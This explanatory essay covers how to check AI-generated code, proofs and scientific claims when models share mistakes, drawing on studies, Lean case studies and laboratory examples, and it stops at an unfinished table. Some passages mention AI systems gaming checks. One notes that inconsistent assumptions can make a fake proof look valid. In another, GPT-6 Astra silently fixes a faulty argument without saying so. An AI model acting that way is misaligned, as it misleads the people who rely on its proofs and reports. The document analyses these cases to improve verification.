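The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a long, flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains them all, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the specification allows a radius of 6, the points fit, but a program that mistakenly uses the circle through all three reports that they don't.

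Ron and colleagues conclude that the shared failures reveal weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis of the faults only partly supports this, because the circle conditions are difficult but not ambiguous. They did find ambiguity in two other conditions, which don't make clear how to measure an angle. The two ways of measuring it are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different answers in borderline cases because the programs round numbers before comparing them. Knight and Leveson likewise believed that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from ambiguity, though they used a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

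The remedy depends on whether a passage is ambiguous or merely difficult. The car-hire firm can remove its ambiguity by writing "aged 19 or over", but clearer wording won't help a programmer who uses the wrong circle. A useful experiment would give different programmers separately written specifications of the same task. Shape of Code reports finding no published study of how much a common specification contributes to shared mistakes.

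Failures also overlap when the requirements are clear. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, each with a precise description and one correct behaviour. After removing programs that failed basic tests, the researchers measured how often a single program, or a majority vote among several, passed every test for a problem. They also calculated how much voting would have helped if failures had been independent.

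| Programs voting | Fully correct | Share of the independent gain achieved | Same share, all programs from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | n/a | n/a |
| 3 | 90% | 43% | 27% |
| 5 | 91% | 44% | 24% |

Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt. But the best pair of models was fully correct 97% of the time, while GPT-OSS 120B alone reached 98%. As with the panels of AI judges, a more varied group was not necessarily more accurate than its best member. The overlap was also greater on *edge cases*, inputs such as the largest or smallest permitted value, or the boundary in the "over 18" example. Most of the 12 models were small or several generations old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current frontier models.

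Programs can also share a misunderstanding without failing on the same inputs. For one problem about how values connect on a grid, the team found 16 different patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs. Most came from the same mistake of using totals, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring the layout. Counting how often programs fail on the same inputs can therefore understate how often they share a cause of error.

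### Tests of general properties

Another way to avoid wrong expected outputs is to write tests that don't need them. A *property-based test* generates many inputs and checks a *property*, a statement that should be true for every valid input. *PBT-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a program that sorts numbers. The output must be in order and contain the same numbers as the input. The testing tool generates random lists and checks both properties. If the program drops a repeated number from one of these lists, the test fails, and the tool searches for the smallest list that shows the fault.

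In property-based testing, the test writer doesn't have to work out the right answer for each input. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, propose the method partly because models often predict exact outputs wrongly. But the test writer still has to choose the properties and describe which inputs are valid, and can get either wrong.

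A property-based test could catch the circle error. The test would choose a centre, generate three random points within 6 units of it, and check that the program reports that they fit in a circle of radius 6. They must fit, because the test chose them from inside such a circle. A program with the wrong method would soon fail, and writing the test wouldn't require knowing how to find the smallest circle.

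The "over 18" error is harder to catch this way. One sensible property is that if the firm accepts a driver of one age, it also accepts older drivers, but both the right function and the wrong one satisfy this. A property that sets the exact boundary would have to state whether 18-year-olds may rent, which is what the model misunderstood.

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (ICML 2026), Holloway, Wang and colleagues used property-based tests written by AI models to check programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Of the programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, 2.8–15.3% failed a property-based test. On one benchmark, 3.6–7.4% failed even after also passing a hidden test suite. Different models took turns writing the properties, and the results indicated that the failure rates did not come from models favouring their own programs.

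In a manual audit, 26% of the failures revealed bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions, which adds to the evidence of faults in human-written test material. A wrong property can reject a correct program, so the failure rate can differ from the error rate. The results also don't show how often the program and the property shared a misunderstanding, because those cases would pass.

Property-based tests can also find unknown bugs in large systems. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used two LLM-based test writers on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 were duplicates of reports that other people had filed after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and fixed 23.

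The source of a property matters as much as the source of an expected output. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that infers properties from both code and documentation. A property inferred from documentation can show that the code is wrong, but one inferred from faulty code may just describe the fault.

### Which remedy addresses which cause

The remedies differ in whether they prevent a model from copying faulty code, correct a shared misunderstanding, or do both.

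| Remedy | Prevents copying from faulty code | Corrects a shared misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests without seeing the code | Yes, unless the fault enters through a description of the code | No |
| Have another model write the tests | Only if it can't see the code either | Only if it understands the requirement differently |
| Test general properties | Yes, if the properties don't come from the code | Sometimes, if a property conflicts with the mistake |
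| Use examples from someone who knows the requirement | Yes, if that person doesn't take the answers from the program | Yes, for the cases the examples include |
| Use records from real use | Yes, if they come from outside the program | Yes, if they include the relevant case and the recorded outcome was right |

Having a different model write the tests helps little if it can see the code, since buggy code misled all eleven models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Hiding the code takes little effort and should come first, but a second model may still misread the requirement in the same way as the first.

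One human-written example can settle a misunderstanding. If the car-hire firm supplies a case in which an 18-year-old must be refused, the faulty function fails it. But the example only helps if the two readings give different answers for it. The students in 1986 and the coding agents in 2026 all received 15 worked examples, and many of their programs still contained shared mistakes.

Records from real use can include cases that nobody thought to put in a test. The firm's past bookings might show that staff turned away an 18-year-old. But staff may have applied the rule wrongly, or the firm may have changed it since. If the records come from an earlier version of the program, they may include wrong results caused by its bugs.

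Comparing several separately written programs can help a developer find the cases that need a person's answer. If one program refuses 18-year-olds and the others accept them, the developer can ask the firm about that age instead of following the majority. If every program wrongly accepts them, the developer needs an example or a record from the firm to find the mistake.

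## Calculators, solvers and proof checkers

A test tries one input at a time, so the car-hire firm's faulty function can pass any number of tests that skip age 18. Solvers and proof checkers can cover every age at once. But someone must first translate the claim from ordinary language into a statement the tool can process, which researchers call *formalization*. The tool checks only the translation, so if two models misread the claim in the same way, it can confirm their mistaken version for every case.

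### From arithmetic to proof

A calculator returns the value of a numerical expression. Most software stores decimals approximately, which is why Python gives 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2. Exact arithmetic with fractions gives 3/10.

A *computer algebra system* also works with symbols. For example, it can factor x² − 1 into (x − 1)(x + 1). It normally returns an answer without a proof, and it can lose a condition. SymPy simplifies x²/x to x, although the original expression is undefined at x = 0.

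A *constraint solver* takes a list of conditions and looks for values that satisfy all of them. SAT solvers handle conditions on yes-or-no variables, and SMT solvers add numbers and other kinds of data. In his lecture slides, de Moura, who created the SMT solver Z3, lists three possible results:

- **Sat** means that values exist. The solver usually supplies them, and anyone can check them by substitution.
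- **Unsat** means that no values exist. The user has to trust the solver on this, unless it also produces a proof that a separate program can check.
- **Unknown** means that the solver could not decide.

For the car-hire rule, a developer could ask the solver for an age that satisfies "age ≥ 18" but not "age > 18". The solver would return 18, the only age at which the two readings differ, without anyone having to think of testing it. But someone has to supply both readings. If a model writes "age ≥ 18" both in the program and in the rule the program should follow, the solver will find no difference.

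A *proof assistant* handles much more general statements, including most of mathematics. It usually needs a person or a model to supply the proof, which it then checks step by step. Lean, also created by de Moura, is the proof assistant used in most of the recent AI work described below.

### What Lean checks

A Lean user writes a statement and then a proof, often with the help of *tactics*, commands that search for steps and fill them in. Lean passes the resulting proof to its *kernel*, a comparatively small program that checks every inference against fixed rules. Nobody has to trust the tactics or the model that wrote the proof, because the kernel should reject any wrong step.

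The user still has to trust the kernel, the *axioms* (statements that Lean accepts without proof) and the definitions in the theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks. It recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, which calls for the strictest check.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue double ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem, given the material it builds on |
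| List of axioms | Shows unfinished proofs and extra axioms anywhere in that material |
| lean4checker | Replays the stored proofs, which catches code that bypassed the kernel |
| Comparator | Builds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves a statement the user wrote separately |

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude's proof of the theorem took about eleven days, uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no gaps. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

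None of the four checks can tell whether the formal statement means what the user intended.

### Subtraction that stops at zero

Suppose a model translates "subtracting one from a whole number makes it smaller" as:

```lean
theorem smaller (n : ℕ) : n - 1 < n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0. They include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. At n = 0 the theorem therefore reduces to 0 < 0, which is false. The original claim is true of the integers, but this version has no proof. The failed attempt to prove it at least gives someone a reason to check the translation.

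The opposite error gives no such warning. "Subtracting one from a whole number never gives a negative number" is false for the integers, since 0 − 1 is −1. With natural numbers, it becomes:

```lean
theorem never_negative (n : ℕ) : 0 ≤ n - 1
```

This is true, and Lean accepts a one-line proof of it. Two models that both translate "whole number" as ℕ would both report a false claim as confirmed by Lean.

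Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a similar version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It looks right, but it lets a, b and c be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone who knows Lean can spot this in two lines of code.

Other statements are much longer. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, Lean's expert-reviewed library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which says that every such group is on a known list. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list.

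According to the post, the proof's success is the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If a bad definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if the statement requires only that every group be on the list, adding a group that doesn't belong would leave it true, and the proof wouldn't reveal the error.

### When the assumptions contradict each other

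A theorem with contradictory assumptions can have any conclusion at all. Suppose it assumes both P and not-P, and let Q be any other statement:

1. P is true, so "P or Q" is true.
2. P is false, so the true part of "P or Q" must be Q.

A translation can accidentally introduce a contradiction. If a model translates "let n be a negative whole number" as a natural number n with n < 0, no such n exists. Lean's kernel will then accept a proof that n is prime, that n equals 7, or that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The kernel is correct to accept these proofs, because any statement follows from contradictory assumptions.

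Listing the axioms won't expose this contradiction, because it is in the theorem's own assumptions. In a Lean discussion forum, Rute (2025) mentions that placing inconsistent variables before a theorem is a simple way for an AI to make a proof look believable, but adds that such tricks had been rare. One defence is to ask for an example that Lean can confirm satisfies every assumption, which nobody could supply for the negative natural number.

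A contradiction in Lean itself is worse, because it makes every theorem provable. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that the security firm found with GPT-5.6. Lean's definition of a text-slicing function returned an empty string for a very distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and a few lines were enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem from that.

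The blue ticks appeared beside this proof, but the problem was visible in its list of axioms. The list included an extra axiom, which Lean adds when a proof uses the option to trust compiled code.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately.

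De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain data types. A week-old version of nanoda did check that part, but a different bug made it wrongly accept the expression that the kernel had missed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for these data types was ported from the kernel's.

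Paulson (2026) was sceptical in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writing that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialised in security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The model was deliberately searching for bugs, so Paulson may still be right about proofs that people were relying on. But the results show that separately written checkers often fail on different inputs, while ported code inherits the original's mistakes. An invalid proof designed to pass both checkers would be harder to guard against, and strong models may make such proofs easier to produce.

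### How often the translation is wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often models' formal statements differ in meaning from the originals. They had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning that Lean could process it, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

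The best of the eight was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read its error messages. Of its translations, 198 compiled (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%). Three people then reviewed the 67 that compiled but were rejected, and judged 54 of them wrong by majority vote. So the agent produced valid Lean code with the wrong meaning for at least 24% of the textbook statements.

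Lean's error messages produced most of the agent's gain in statements that compiled, but nearly half of that gain consisted of statements that failed the faithfulness test. A likely reason is that the messages concern only whether Lean can process the code, so an agent can remove an error by changing a condition it was supposed to keep.

The judges caught most of the wrong translations. An expert checked 70 of the agent's translations that both judges had accepted, and found 67 correct. At that rate, about six of the 131 accepted translations were wrong, so the judges together missed roughly one wrong translation in ten. This estimate is based on only three observed errors. In a smaller sample from another system, the judges accepted two of the six translations that compiled but that people considered wrong.

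Adding Gemini as a second judge changed little, since it accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems. Most of those were probably right, though Zhang and colleagues don't count the agreement as independent confirmation. The judges also rejected good translations, including 13 of the 67 that people reviewed.

Newer models translate much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of the translations it had written itself without tools. A review of the newer models' 54 rejected translations found real errors in only four.

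Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol carried out this review, so Claude helped to review its own translations. The review procedure had done well when the team tested it against people's verdicts on 69 rejected translations, but the four errors might not include a misreading that Claude made as a translator and repeated as a reviewer. The review also didn't cover translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so it would have missed any mistakes that GPT-5.2 shared with the newer models.

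### Comparing two translations, or translating back

One way to find a bad translation is to make two and use Lean to test whether they are equivalent, which means proving each from the other. But any two true theorems imply each other, so a prover can ignore the first and prove the second from scratch. BEq, the method Zhang and colleagues used, therefore requires each proof to use the statement it starts from.

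They took 40 translations that the expert had confirmed and compared them with 183 other accepted translations of the same statements. BEq proved 113 of the pairs equivalent. The other 70 remain unresolved, since failing to find a proof within a time limit doesn't show that two translations differ in meaning.

Equivalence to a translation that an expert has confirmed is strong evidence that a translation is correct. Equivalence between two unchecked translations is much weaker evidence, because two models that both wrongly choose ℕ will write equivalent statements with the same error. The translations in this test also came from versions of one agent with different tools, so the test provides little evidence on whether separate models make different mistakes.

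The other common method is *back-translation*. A model that hasn't seen the original statement turns the Lean code into prose, and a judge compares the two statements. For the first subtraction example, the model might write "for every natural number n, n − 1 is less than n". That sounds right, and a judge that overlooks Lean's unusual subtraction will approve it. The error becomes visible only if the model explains what the minus sign means in Lean.

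No study appears to have measured how often either method repeats an error that the original translators shared. Trying small values also helps, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the code. For example, at n = 0, Lean would calculate n − 1 as 0, but the integer answer is −1.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction that used that argument. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, including by repairing proofs and correcting statements.

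About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena.

This fits the idea that Lean code protects against such errors, but it's weak evidence for it. The three withdrawals came from one mistake, and a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had a 55% chance of being in one without code. The better argument is that the kernel would have rejected any proof that used the wrong sign in that step.

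Lean code gives this protection only for what it covers. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the manuscript's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, an important result but not the full conjecture.

A written proof can be wrong even when Lean code proves the main theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors without saying so and produced a valid proof. Lean therefore verified the theorem but never checked the written argument.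 A calculator would have exposed the mistake, since at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the faulty product is −1.

Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in a much larger proof, in which OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. Scientific American reported that the Lean certification "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That is reasonable for the theorem, but the paper's intermediate steps differ from the code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result uses five and is therefore weaker. The team doesn't claim that the paper's lemma is wrong, but a mathematician who wants to reuse it has to check it separately.

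Models can help find such mismatches. When the team told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes, though being told where to look probably made this much easier.

### An assumption that many papers shared

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster algorithms exist, but the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Computer scientists used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

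Aaronson (2026) reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). Because √log n grows without limit, n/√log n eventually falls below δn for any δ > 0. But √log n doubles only when log n quadruples, for instance when n goes from a thousand to a trillion, so the result matters much more to theory than to the speed of practical SAT solvers.

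The refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof. Lance Fortnow discussed it that week in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on his and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026), and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A follow-up post on the blog also mentions proofs by Anthropic. A Lean theorem about running time depends on how the code defines an algorithm and counts its steps, but a mistake in those definitions would be unlikely to explain why several other proofs reached the same conclusion.

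A panel of AI judges would have been a poor check on this assumption because the models had learned from papers that relied on it. A search would have returned many of the same papers. Lean's kernel could accept the refutation because its rules include no assumption about how hard 3-SAT is.

Many published theorems have the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this problem is hard". Saha, Xu and Ye's "Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH" contains one. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* cites that paper as later research building on its own results. SETH is a stronger version of the hypothesis, so it is false too.

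A theorem like this is still valid after the refutation, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true, for the same reason that contradictory assumptions prove anything. But the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion. Finding the two points that are furthest apart may still take quadratic time, but researchers now need a different argument that it does. A proof checker would accept the original theorem both before and after the refutation.

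### Programs with proofs

Proof assistants can also check that a program meets its *specification*, a formal statement of what it should do. In February 2026, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. According to de Moura (2026, *Lean*), the translation passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

A proof like this shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out something the program needs to do. For example, if the specification for a compression program required only that decompressing a file restore the original, a program that left every file unchanged would meet it without saving any space.

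Lean's new kernels show how a proof and ordinary tests can complement each other. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. A kernel that rejected every proof would also meet this specification. Practical use shows that con-leche doesn't do this, since it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

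The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Errors could also come from the software that runs con-leche, because a proof about a Lean program describes its logical definition, while the computer runs a compiled version. The two can differ, as they did in the text-slicing function that Trail of Bits found. To reduce this risk, Lean's developers used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Users can run both versions on the same proof, and a compiler bug would have to affect both in the same way to go unnoticed.

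## Laboratory experiments and real-world measurement

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that an assumption about the physical world is true. A measurement can test that assumption even when every document a search finds contains the same mistake, because an instrument's reading depends on the object being measured and not on what people have written about it.

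Suppose a 1950 handbook printed a compound's melting point as 130 °C, although the true value is 103 °C. Later handbooks and websites copied the number, and AI models learned it from them. Every model now answers 130 °C, and every search supports that answer. Someone who traced the copies would find their common origin but not the correct melting point. A chemist who heated a sample would see it melt at 103 °C.

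### How a belief can get back into an experiment

An experiment to test the handbook's number has six steps. The compound determines only the reading in step 3. People or models do the rest, and a belief that the value is 130 °C can affect each part of their work.

1. **State a prediction.** "The sample will melt between 129 and 131 °C" can turn out to be wrong. "The sample will melt at a fairly high temperature" hardly can. Someone also has to think the number is worth testing, and a laboratory that sees the same value everywhere has little reason to.
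2. **Fix the analysis in advance.** The chemist decides how many samples to melt, what counts as melted, and when to discard a reading. A rule made up afterwards could discard 103 °C as an obvious fault.
3. **Measure.** The chemist heats the samples and records the temperatures.
4. **Include controls.** A *control* is a comparison that shows whether the experiment itself works. Benzoic acid melts at about 122 °C, so a thermometer that gives this value for benzoic acid is probably right about the other compound too. In a trial of a treatment, the control is a group that doesn't receive it.
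5. **Interpret.** Impurities lower melting points, so a model that believes in 130 °C can blame a dirty sample. This is a sensible explanation, but it makes a prediction of its own: a purer sample should melt closer to 130 °C.
6. **Replicate.** Another laboratory repeats the test with its own sample and instrument. A second test from the same bottle would repeat any fault in the bottle.

Many experiments also measure a *proxy*, something easier to observe than the thing of interest. A company that wants to know whether a drug prolongs life may measure blood pressure instead. If everyone has the same false belief about how the two are related, even an accurate reading will support the wrong conclusion. The carry-over rate can therefore be close to zero for the reading and much higher for the experiment as a whole.

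### Predicting results that came after training

Laboratories could skip many experiments if models could predict the outcomes. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The questions came from papers that appeared after March 2025, which the team says was after the models were trained, and the models could not search the web. Each question described an experiment and asked for its result as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation.

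The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 14–26% of the questions correctly, and human experts answered about 20% correctly. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options made up 40% of the set, so a model that guessed on those and failed everything else would score 10–13%, just below the weakest model's 14%.

Experts were much better than the models at knowing which predictions to trust. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they rated very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, but it rose with the experts' ratings, so the experts could tell which questions the models were likely to get right.

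This also means the models' misses were concentrated on the same kinds of question. Sehwag and colleagues do not report how often two models missed the same question, but differences in difficulty alone can make errors correlate. Suppose two models are each right on 40% of the more predictable half of the questions and on none of the other half. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both models miss 68% of all questions, compared with 64% if their errors were independent overall. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.25 without any shared misconception. A more useful test would count how often models predict the same wrong result.

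Background that experts selected from earlier papers improved the models' results by about three percentage points on average. Most models did worse with background they had written themselves than with none. This background often contained irrelevant details or misleading assumptions, so a model that plans an experiment from its own summary of the field may start from a mistake.

A model that learned from published papers might expect experiments to succeed more often than they do, because journals publish successful experiments more readily than failures and researchers often don't write up failures at all. SciPredict is a poor test of this bias because its questions also come from published papers. If published experiments succeed more often than experiments in general, a model that always expects success will be right more often on the benchmark than in a laboratory. Testing for the bias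 requires a record that includes the failures.

Training models on research outcomes rather than descriptions may improve their predictions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset of 11,488 pairs of AI research ideas, each with a known winner. Models with 8 billion parameters trained for this task predicted the winner better than frontier models did. But those outcomes are benchmark scores, which computers can produce in large numbers, and physical experiments rarely produce as many results.

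### A protein design campaign with 966 failures

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives a fuller record of failures. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed small proteins meant to bind to 15 target proteins. Each design is a hypothesis that one protein will bind to another. The models screened their candidates with specialist software, so every design had passed a computational check before two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs.

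Of 1,320 designs that passed the software's screening, 354 bound to their targets. The other 966, or 73%, had no confirmed binding, so a judge that approved every design that passed screening would have been wrong about most of them. The 27% success rate was still good for the field, where 10–15% is typical, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked.

None of the 90 designs for one target, maltose-binding protein, had confirmed binding, although one gave a weak signal. At the overall success rate, 90 failures would be practically impossible by chance, so the designs probably failed for a common reason. Anthropic points to the target's smooth, flexible surface, which gives another protein little to hold on to. The models relied on the same kinds of public design software, so a weakness in that software could also have contributed.

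On another target, TNFα, Opus 4.8 succeeded and Mythos Preview failed, although Mythos Preview is generally the more capable model. Anthropic doesn't know why. Two models from one company can therefore share a failure in one case but not in another, and only the laboratory results showed which had happened.

Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because its protein clumped and stuck to other things, which made the measurements inconclusive. It plans further tests to confirm the success rates. Binding is only a proxy for medical usefulness, since a protein that binds firmly to its target is still far from being a drug.

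The same article gives a small example of a mistake in interpreting data. Claude Opus 5 analysed a chemical measurement and identified four peaks that a follow-up test might remove. When it received the follow-up data, it first reported that all four had disappeared, then corrected this to two. The instrument's data were correct, and rechecking them was enough to find the mistake.

### Finding an enzyme and finding out what it does

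Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported a new system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. It contains a row of repeated DNA segments, from which the cell makes RNA guides that direct an enzyme to its target. The new system also has a row of repeats, beside the gene for an enzyme of a type that copies RNA into DNA.

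In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes how Claude agents found the system by searching a database. They worked for 21.5 hours across 949 sessions and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent carried out each task, and a second, running on the same model, reviewed it. The sequences are a better check than the second agent's review, because anyone can look them up and count the repeats.

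Whether the system works like CRISPR is a separate question, and a database can't answer it. The evidence differs a lot from one claim to the next:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The enzyme's gene, a partner gene and the repeats occur together | DNA sequences in the database |
| The repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs | Laboratory tests and published data on an infection |
| The enzyme is active | Not yet shown |
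| The enzyme works on those RNAs | Not yet shown |
| The system has a particular use for the virus | Unknown |

The preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, says the results suggest that the RNAs direct the enzyme. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests partly on the system's resemblance to known ones, and other models trained on the same CRISPR papers would probably suggest it too. The new system also lacks the *cas* genes found nearby in CRISPR systems.

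Experiments are still needed to establish what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the virus controls the whole system, according to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*. Anthropic's page, last updated in late October, still describes the function as unknown.

There is also a dispute about who found the system first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist associated with the University of Copenhagen, had worked on it for four years, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026). The Irish Times reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had shared its unpublished research with Claude. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. Mestre called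 the two findings essentially the same but did not allege deliberate copying, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

The two teams' findings count as separate evidence only if the teams worked independently. Even then, finding the sequences twice wouldn't establish what the enzyme does.

Some genome searches are followed by experiments that test what the genes do. *Small serine recombinases are markers for antiphage defense system discovery* (Duerkop, 2026) reports a search for genes that protect bacteria against viruses, and follow-up experiments that supported one family of proteins as a new class of defence.

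### When software interprets the measurement

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Software plans the experiments, robots carry them out, and more software interprets the results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

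The laboratory used X-ray diffraction to find out what each powder contained. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's software compared each pattern with the one predicted for the target compound to determine whether the robots had made it. The patterns were real measurements, but different compounds can have similar patterns, and software that starts from the expected compound may accept a poor match.

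Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that many of the A-Lab's diffraction patterns fitted the predicted structures too poorly to reliably establish what the powders were or how pure they were. They concluded that the A-Lab had not made a large number of previously unknown materials.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab paper's lead authors, replied that the criticism contained errors. In December 2023, he published more data, which he argued confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World, he also accepted that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had, and said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

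The team later analysed the patterns again by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. The resulting *Author Correction* made three changes:

- It confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and removed the other four from the total, because X-ray diffraction alone could not settle them.
- It withdrew one further compound, which the team had included in the software's training data by mistake.
- It explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

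The original 41 successes therefore became 36. The correction largely concedes the critics' point about novelty. It supports most of the software's identifications, although the original team did the reanalysis. Analysing the same patterns a third time is unlikely to settle the four doubtful cases. They need a different kind of measurement, whose errors don't depend on how similar two diffraction patterns look.

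### A trial with 153 novices

Models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, and some researchers inferred that they would also help beginners in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The trial randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks.

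The team took several precautions against seeing what it expected. It registered the main outcome before the trial began and the statistical plan before learning which participants had used models. The staff who assessed participants' samples also didn't know who had used them. The team lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial, but did so before learning which group each participant was in.

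The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models achieved this, compared with five of the 76 without. The table compares these results with two earlier expectations, one from the team's planning and one from a survey of subject experts and *superforecasters* (people with strong records of predicting events).

| | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
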